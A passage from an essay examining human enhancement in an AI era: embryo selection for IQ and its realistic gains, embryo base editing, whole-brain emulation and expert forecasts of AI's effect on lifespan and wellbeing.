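Each g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2). Each β is that variant's effect, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling.

To use a score on embryos, a clinic fertilises several eggs and removes a few cells from each embryo after five or six days. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is:

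gain = E(n) × r × σ × 0.71

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and is 1.54 for ten draws. The score's accuracy, r, is the square root of the share of variance the score explains. σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The factor of 0.71 is about √½, and it is included because full siblings show only half the genetic variance of the whole population.

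With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 15 × 0.71, or about 5 points. That would move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. The table shows the gain in IQ points for other cases.

| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 19% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
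| 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

The middle column matches the best accuracy a company has reported. The last column comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis. It estimates that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in current intelligence scores, and it treats about 9 points as the upper bound for ten embryos. Better intelligence tests would raise the 33% to at least 44%.

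### What lowers the gain

Many couples never have ten embryos to choose from. A woman of 40 often gets only one or two usable embryos from a round of IVF, and selection is impossible with only one. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to become a baby. If half of all transfers fail and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds, the gain from ten embryos at 10% accuracy falls from 5.2 points to about 3.8. With five embryos, it falls from 3.9 to about 2.2.

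Scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. A variant may be associated with high test results partly because parents who carry it provide a more stimulating home, but sibling embryos would all grow up in the same home. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, this problem mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits. Saskia Selzam and colleagues (2019) found that scores for IQ and school achievement predicted about 60% better between families than within them. A loss of that size would cut the 5 points to about 3.

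Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and the scores work worse for everyone else. Florian Privé and colleagues (2022) built scores for 245 traits from British data. On average, the scores explained about half as much variance in people of Chinese ancestry as in British people, and less than a fifth as much in people of Nigerian ancestry. If scores for IQ follow the same pattern, the 5 points would shrink to 3.6 for a Chinese couple and about 2 for a Nigerian one.

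*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* describes two further problems, drawing on work by Patrick Turley and colleagues. Researchers fit the scores to adults who grew up decades ago, and the same variants may have smaller or different effects in children who grow up in another environment. Selecting for one trait can also change another. In Turley's example, choosing embryos for educational attainment may raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

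### Repeated selection

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated the gains from selection with a much better score. They assumed that predicted IQ varies among sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which, by the formula above, means the score explains half the variance. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points, the best of a hundred 18.8, and the best of a thousand 24.3. They concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects on society within 50 years.

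They thought a second technology could change that. If scientists could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory:

1. Create a batch of embryos and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat, and transfer only an embryo from the last batch to a womb.

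Each round of selection might take months instead of the roughly 25 years of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 IQ points. With a genetic score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, five rounds would add about 25 points at most. The real gain would be smaller, because selection uses up genetic variation and because each round reshuffles the DNA, separating the variants the score measures from the ones that affect the brain. Cells also pick up mutations while they grow in dishes. Nobody knows whether thousands of small genetic effects would still add up in a person who had nearly all of them, because no such person has ever lived.

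Scientists have managed the central step, growing working eggs from stem cells, in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan reported healthy pups from eggs grown entirely in dishes. Doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's team in Kyoto multiplied early human forerunners of eggs and sperm more than ten-billion-fold, but the cells did not mature. By the end of 2025 nobody had reported a working human egg grown from stem cells.

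In September 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University described a different method, which puts the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg and makes the egg discard half the chromosomes. They fertilised 82 eggs made this way. About 9% grew for six days, the stage at which clinics usually transfer embryos, and all of those had the wrong chromosomes. Hayashi told the Guardian the same year that lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. Repeated selection would be harder than making one good egg, because the eggs would have to stay healthy through several rounds.

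### What companies sell

Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). In September 2026 the company published an IQ model that uses about 7 million genetic variants. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and the model explained about 19% of the variation in their cognitive results.

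Nucleus calculates that the top and bottom embryos out of ten would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. But parents who don't use the service would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the relevant gain is half that, or about 7.2 points. The formula above gives 7.1, so the company's calculation is sound if its 19% figure is accurate.

Even at that accuracy, the higher-scoring of two sibling embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) studied 28 large families and found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended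 that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that selecting embryos with the IQ predictor from Herasight, a competitor, would add 6 to 9 points. Herasight has publicly called Nucleus's earlier predictions unreliable. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* puts the accuracy of Herasight's score at about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them, a much smaller drop than Selzam found. At 0.36, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 6 points, and a gain of 9 would require more than 60 embryos or a more accurate score.

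The companies also predict disease. Nucleus claimed in *Genomics Goes Public*, a press release from October 2025, that couples with just five embryos could expect to cut the risk of common diseases such as diabetes by more than half. Independent findings are more mixed. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score can reduce relative risk substantially, while merely avoiding embryos with very high scores does little. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports that another team modelled a choice among ten embryos and found that the reduction was usually very small and highly uncertain. Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure relative or absolute risk, since halving a 1% risk is a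 50% relative reduction but spares only one child in 200.

Parents also gain less on each trait when they select for several at once. If they give equal weight to five unrelated traits, the gain on each falls by a factor of √5, so a gain of 5 IQ points shrinks to about 2.

Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the start-ups have exposed a divide among scientists. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening had too little evidence behind it for clinics to offer, and that choosing embryos for intelligence or height was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The sceptics' strongest argument is that every figure for IQ comes from a model, and no one has yet compared children selected by polygenic screening with children who were not.

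### Why editing is harder than choosing

Selection can only pick from the variants parents pass on, but editing could add variants that neither parent has. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which early embryos do badly. Base editors change a single letter of DNA and cut only one strand, which embryos repair well.

The most detailed test so far comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes using a base editor on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin. When the researchers injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the cells they checked had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one and 16% in neither. Eight of 25 embryos grew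 normally past the first few days. When they instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor, all 19 embryos stopped growing.

One of the two kinds of error that remained was off-target editing. An editor finds its target by matching a short sequence, so it can also change similar sequences elsewhere in the genome. The editor aimed at the haemoglobin genes changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected off-target sites, and at the worst of them it did so almost as often as at the intended site. The editor aimed at PCSK9 made almost no off-target edits, so choosing the target sequence carefully helps a great deal.

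The other error is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry an edit and others don't. Jerabek and colleagues found it in seven of the nine embryos they could check. They injected most of the embryos after the chromosomes had doubled, so the editor had to change four copies of the gene instead of two. Mosaicism also makes testing unreliable, because a clinic samples the cells that will form the placenta, and these may differ from the cells that will form the child.

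The study's June preprint reported no large deletions, but the final version, published in *Nature* in September, was less reassuring. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) says that the researchers did find some large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR causes. Egli said that it is "currently not possible" to use the method safely to have children.

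These edits had only one or two targets, and raising intelligence would take many more. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) found 3,952 places in the genome associated with years of schooling, each typically with only a week or two of extra school. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, matching the 5 points from embryo selection would take 25 edits. If each edit worked in 61% of cells, only about four cells in a million would have all 25. If each worked in 99%, 78% of cells would have them all, but every extra edit would add off-target errors.

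Editors would also have to know which variants to change. A variant in a polygenic score is often just a neighbour of the one that has the effect. That doesn't matter for selection, because neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, but editing only the neighbour would achieve nothing.

The new companies in this field mostly talk about disease. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up led by Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025. It says it wants to prevent inherited disease and will first study whether editing can be safe.

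### What the law allows

Choosing embryos and editing them fall under different rules:

| Country | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ | Editing embryos in a laboratory | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal | Legal in most states, without federal money | The FDA may not consider applications |
| United Kingdom | Not permitted | Legal with a licence, up to 14 days | A crime |
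| China | Not permitted | Legal up to 14 days | A crime, with up to seven years in prison |

The American ban on pregnancies from edited embryos is a clause that Congress first added to the FDA's budget in 2015. Congress has to keep renewing it, so the ban could lapse without a vote to legalise such pregnancies. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains that Egli's team relied on other funders, including the technology-transfer arm of a Czech research institute, because federal money can't pay for research that harms embryos.

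British scientists can edit embryos for research. A team led from the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to study a gene that embryos need for early development. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. British law also bars clinics from using eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

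China tightened its law after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison under rules on medical practice, and a criminal offence specific to such work took effect in 2021. Ethical guidelines from 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

Attitudes toward embryo editing may be changing faster than the law. In 2025, three international bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A year later, some scientists worried that the Columbia preprint was a sign that the United States was becoming more willing to enhance embryos, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

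### What AI adds

AI could help distinguish genetic variants that have a real effect from harmless ones nearby. AlphaGenome, a program Google DeepMind released in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of nearby genes. It doesn't predict how clever someone will be, and DeepMind said it had not designed the program to make predictions from a person's whole genome. AI can also design better gene-editing tools. The company Profluent used a language model to design OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that worked about as well in human cells as the standard one and made fewer off-target cuts.

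More accurate scores depend mainly on data. A common approximation for the share of variance that a score explains is:

R² = h² × N h² / (N h² + M)

Here h² is the share of variance that the measured variants could explain if their effects were known exactly, N is the number of people in the study, and M is the number of independent stretches of DNA whose effects researchers have to estimate. M is often put at about 60,000. With h² at 33%, a study of 100,000 people gives a score that explains about 12% of the variance, and a study of a million gives one that explains 28%. If AI could rule out half of the stretches in advance, the smaller study's score would explain about 17%. That would be a useful gain, but no algorithm could take the score past 33% without data on rarer variants.

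An algorithm also cannot supply results for people whom nobody has tested. Separating the effects of genes from those of the home takes large numbers of siblings with both DNA data and good test results, and Nucleus had only about 40,000. Follow-up data are even scarcer, because the first child known to have come from an embryo with a polygenic score was born in 2020, after screening for disease, and will not turn 20 until 2040.

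### The twenty-year wait

If clinics first used a technique in 2035, the first babies would be born in about 2036 and turn 20 in about 2056. The proposal to enhance humans before building superintelligence would need a halt that lasted beyond 2056 if it relied on embryos.

The effect on the population would come later still. IVF accounts for about 2.6% of births in the United States. If each of those children gained 5 IQ points, the average for all children born that year would rise by 0.13 points. More parents might turn to IVF if they saw others doing so, and *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that companies like Herasight already pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

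Neither selection nor embryo editing can enhance today's adults. Someone who is 30 today would be about 60 when the first children born using a technique introduced in 2035 turned 20, and could benefit only from what those children went on to do.

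## Could a human mind be copied into a computer?

Whole-brain emulation, or mind uploading, would create a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as the original would. Because it would start from an adult brain, it could in principle be used on people who are already alive, unlike embryo selection. It would also offer speed and easy copying, which implants can't provide.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the standard roadmap, which comes down to four steps:

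1. Preserve a brain and take images of all of it, fine enough to show single connections.
2. Trace every neuron and every connection through the images.
3. Turn that structure into a working model by adding how each part responds to signals.
4. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings.

A chatbot trained on someone's diary would not be an emulation, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it had none.

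Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they knew what each part does. This is probably feasible only if the brain has a level of detail below which finer details don't matter. Turbulent water has no such level, but computers do, because a program can imitate an old machine by copying its ones and zeros and ignoring its electrons. Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought the right level for a brain lay between the firing of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

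### Scanning the tissue

Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. Researchers fix dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice with an electron microscope. Preservation is fairly advanced. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain with its connections apparently intact. A human brain starts to decay soon after the blood stops flowing, so preservation would have to begin very close to the moment of death.

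The largest complete wiring diagram comes from a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and includes 125 million connections. The table shows how far mapping has progressed in other animals.

| Nervous system | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it (1986) |
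| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,000 | All of it (2024) |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | All of it (2026) |
| Mouse, brain | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% (2025) |
| Human, brain | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% (2024) |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Connections are also denser in mammals. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the female fly's brain, but 523 million connections, about ten times as many. Software found those connections automatically, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

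The next big target is a whole mouse brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that scanning one would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so at the same rate, scanning one would take 60,000 microscopes about five years and cost $600 billion to $900 billion. The images would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives, though AI-based compression might shrink the data as much as 128-fold.

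Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. It swells the tissue so that light microscopes can show details that would otherwise be too small. It also preserves labels on particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly can't detect.

### How AI has cut the cost of tracing

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. The roundworm project took 15 years, and its researchers followed neurons from one printed image to the next with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. AI programs now do most of the tracing, and people correct the mistakes, which is called proofreading.

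In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. The female fly map of 2024 took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about half an hour per neuron. The male map took 44 years of labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is also about half an hour per neuron, so the labour per neuron did not fall between the two maps. However, the male project began years before the best current tracing programs existed.

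Mammal neurons take longer to correct because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. The Wellcome Trust expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7 billion to $21 billion, far more than scanning it.

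Newer AI may remove most of that cost. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER makes about a tenth as many errors on mouse neurons as earlier programs, and its developers estimate that this could make proofreading a mouse brain up to 84 times faster. If costs fell by the same factor, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million, about as much as the scanning. E11 Bio (2024) is also trying to reduce the work, by giving each neuron a "barcode" of proteins so that software can match up its broken pieces.

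*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a wiring diagram of a human brain would cost about $86 billion, compared with $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. But the trend behind this projection comes from worms, flies and baby fish. As AI makes tracing cheaper, microscopes and tissue handling will also make up a larger share of the cost, and better software does less to reduce those expenses.

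### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. Sandberg and Bostrom listed a complete emulation of a simple animal like this one as an early milestone, before insects, mice and people, and nobody has reached it yet.

A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons. It leaves out how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the neurons' electrical properties (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the connections. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram would suggest.

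As many as 40% to 50% of the connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex. A model of a typical worm can ignore this variation, but an emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce that person's connections.

One of the most detailed worm models, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and controls a simulated body that moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its builders adjusted the connections until the model's activity matched recordings from real worms, so the match is not an independent test of the model. Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, and the team estimated that predicting two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

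Models of the fruit fly have done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built one from the female fly's wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, so that stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. When they compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, mainly on feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

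That is an impressive result for such a simple model, which assumes that all neurons have the same electrical properties and stay silent until stimulated, and leaves out learning and hormones. These simplifications may matter little for reflexes like feeding. They would matter much more in a person, because Mineault notes that fixed wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does, while learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex.

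### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of existing parts. Shiu's model serves as the brain, and a physics program simulates a body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain model sends commands through a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these should affect turning or speed.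 Separate programs, already trained to imitate walking flies, then move the legs. The fly has simulated vision, but this has little effect on its behavior. It can't learn, and its level of hunger doesn't change.

The walking proves little, as an experiment with a mismatched brain and body shows. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that another team used a network based on the roundworm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so if a worm's wiring can make a fly walk, the trained parts of the system must account for much of the walking.

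Eon Systems agrees that its fly does not show that structure alone can reproduce behaviour. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standards, an emulation of an individual animal would have to keep that animal's memories and skills. They suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the copy responds as trained. The test would not work on Eon's fly, because the company did not build it from a trained animal and the model cannot store what an animal has learned.

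The male fly's wiring diagram should lead to better models because it includes the nerve cord, which connects the brain to the muscles. After its release in September 2026, people on social media attached it to video games, including one in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could check did not really connect sensation to movement. The creator of the music game demonstration said the fly had learned only one track.

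### What researchers must still measure in living brains

To turn structure into a model, researchers need to know how living neurons behave. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons. In mice, they cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1%, but that method takes only two readings a second, too slow to catch individual signals.

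Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult. They propose to record brain activity in small animals and then map the wiring of the same brains, work out how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply what they learn to scans of larger brains. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset of this kind, which combines activity and wiring from one young zebrafish.

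AI is well suited to finding such rules, but it can learn them only from existing measurements. Rules learned from fish may also fail in people. Doctors can check them against human tissue removed during surgery, but the samples are small.

Running the finished model looks like the easiest of the four steps. If each neuron is modelled as a simple unit, a whole mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, and a single advanced AI chip can already do the calculations fast enough. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, far fewer than large AI data centres have. The chips would also have to exchange signals very quickly, and the number needed would rise steeply if the model had to include the chemistry inside each neuron.

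### How soon could it happen?

Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". By contrast, Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that superintelligence would quickly lead to uploading. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, likewise thought in 2021 that AI able to automate science could produce digital people soon after it arrives.

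Scanning a human brain does not have to take decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that it would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, about as many as one large factory. That is far less effort than the electron-microscope figures above imply. Proportionally more microscopes and people could speed up every step except the chemical preparation, which would still take several weeks.

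Learning the rules by which structure determines behaviour, and proving that they work, will probably cause the longer delay. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large supply of AI researchers could make a big difference. They would still need to record from living animals, and a mistake that would be tolerable in a model of a fly might ruin a person's memory or judgement. Amodei's estimate therefore seems more likely than a very fast arrival, unless a superintelligence could work out the rules from much less data than human scientists need.

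### Would the copy be the same person?

Suppose a dying woman has her brain scanned, and a computer then runs a mind that remembers her childhood and believes it is her. If that belief is true, emulation has saved her life and perhaps given her a faster mind. Otherwise, she has died and the mind in the computer is someone else with her memories, so emulation has enhanced nobody.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the woman would survive. If a better scanner left her brain unharmed, she would get up from the table while the copy woke in the computer, and few people would say that she had moved into the machine. Destroying her brain would not seem to change who the copy is. Schneider also points out that people, like other objects, follow a continuous path through space. On that view, a person can't jump into a computer across the room, let alone into several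 at once.

The usual reply is to make the change gradual. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a person's brain each month with devices that do exactly what the lost neurons did. After one month she would surely still be herself, and no later month seems to be the one in which she dies. After 100 months her mind would run entirely on devices, and it would apparently still be hers. Chalmers then asks why it should matter if the process took hours or seconds instead. If speed doesn't matter, a person might survive even a scan that destroyed her brain, though he sees a serious reason for doubt in the case where a copy is made and the original is left unharmed.

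Small steps can still add up to a large change, so the woman's consciousness might fade while her behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because she would then sincerely describe vivid colours and pains that she hardly experienced, even though nothing was wrong with her reasoning. But the argument assumes that copying what neurons do is enough to preserve experience, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Schneider and Joseph Corabi have argued that even gradual replacement may not preserve the person.

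On the view Derek Parfit defended in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), if someone in the future has the woman's memories, character and plans, that is about as good for her as ordinary survival, even if that person is not strictly identical to her. Someone who accepts this could reasonably choose emulation, while someone who sides with Schneider would see it as choosing death. No experiment could settle which of them was right, since a perfect copy would say it had survived in either case.

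Gradual replacement is easier to accept as survival than scanning is, but much harder to carry out. The method in the scanning roadmap works on dead tissue. Chalmers's version of gradual replacement needs billions of devices that can each stand in for a neuron in a living brain, and today's implants don't replace neurons.

### What copyable people would change

Even if emulation saved no one from death, it would create new people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky assumes that these people would be conscious and deserve human rights, and considers how they would change the world.

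He expects the economy to grow explosively. For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, better technology produced more food and goods, and those supported a still larger population. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Copying minds would restore it, because a society could add people by adding computers. A copy running 100 times as fast as a brain would do a year's work in less than four days.

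Much of this growth may come from AI first. If only superintelligence can make emulation work, the economy will already have AI workers that anyone can copy and speed up, so digital people will add less growth. Karnofsky's other predictions depend less on whether AI or digital people arrive first.

Researchers could learn much more about human life, for example by giving copies of one person different upbringings or habits and comparing the results. This would raise ethical problems, since every copy would be a person. Digital people could also live without ageing or disease, in surroundings of their own design.

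But whoever controlled the computers would have the same power over those surroundings, and could use it to imprison people or make them suffer. Karnofsky worries most that such a regime could be permanent. Dictatorships have often weakened when a ruler died or conditions changed, but a digital ruler would never have to die and could program the virtual world to prevent any change that threatened the regime.

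## What do forecasters expect?

Amodei and Kurzweil each argue for their own dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects testable forecasts from hundreds of people. Its members expect much smaller changes to human lives than either man does, even if AI progresses rapidly.

### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The surveys are monthly, and the typical expert spends 44 minutes on each. On many questions, participants give a range as well as a best guess, and they earn more if their forecasts are accurate.

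People with strong views may be more likely to take part. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were under-represented. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. The panel also has no category for biologists or doctors, which weighting can't fix, so its experts probably know more about AI than about ageing.

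Many LEAP questions ask what will happen if AI progress by the end of 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. The first survey defined the three scenarios in detail, and the table gives some of their main features.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | AI helps laboratories make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days, and creates cancer cures for individual patients |
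| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of eight-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Load one in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, so progress could be rapid by this measure even if hospitals barely use AI. In mathematics, AI has already gone well beyond the slow scenario by solving famous open problems.

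### Sixteen more years by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results from the tenth survey, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The median expert expects US period life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

A 16-year gain in life expectancy between 2023 and 2100 would be only somewhat larger than the gain of about 13 years over the previous 77 years, from 1946 to 2023.

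| | Gain over 77 years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 2023 | 13 years | 0.17 years |
| Slow AI, 2023 to 2100 | 6 years | 0.08 years |
| Rapid AI, 2023 to 2100 | 16 years | 0.21 years |

The experts expect progress to slow to less than half its past rate if AI develops slowly, and to speed up by about a quarter if AI develops rapidly. Even the rapid forecast is far below escape velocity (a gain of one year per year) and below the 0.3 years per year that Olshansky and colleagues call radical.

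An average lifespan of 95 would still be hard to achieve. By the formula used earlier for the risk of death, it would require cutting that risk at every age to about a quarter of today's level, or slowing ageing by about 30% from the age of 30. Cures for cancer and heart disease would not be enough, so the median expert seems to expect either very broad medical progress or some success against ageing itself.

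One reason the forecast is not higher is that period life expectancy responds slowly to new medicine. In 2100 the death rates of the very old will reflect treatments they received over many decades. If a drug that slows ageing arrived in 2060, people aged 90 in 2100 would have been 50 at the time, too old to get its full benefit. People born in 2100 could also live much longer than that year's period life expectancy if medicine kept improving.

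The rapid scenario also stops short of superintelligence, describing AI that can surpass the best human workers by 2030. It leaves each forecaster to imagine what happens in the following 70 years.

Medians also hide unlikely but extreme outcomes. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of a cure for ageing could still give a median forecast below 100. In the same survey, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, but gives a one-in-ten chance that they will grow by at least 10%.

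Finally, many forecasters wrote that gains in lifespan would be uneven across income groups. If about 15% of people lived to 150 and everyone else to 85, the average would be roughly 95. It would also be roughly 95 if most people lived to about that age, so the forecast could describe either outcome. Optimists on the panel replied that AI would address the main causes of death in ways most Americans could use. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years just by catching up.

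Poverty is the main factor in the forecasts for other countries. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. But many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because many of the people who die lack decent health care. Some thought AI would save more lives by making poor countries richer.

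The forecasters don't expect people to rate their longer lives much higher. The global average is now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, regardless of how fast AI develops. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 moved the global score much, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. Longer lives can still add good years even if the score stays flat. Someone who rates her life at 7 throughout has 16 more good years if she lives to 95 instead of 79.

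### A forecast that was not a probability

A single forecast of life expectancy requires a probability for each scenario. In LEAP's first report, forecasters predicted that at the end of 2030, 23% of LEAP panelists would choose rapid progress as the best match for what had happened, and 28% would choose slow progress. These predicted shares of panelists can be mistaken for the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

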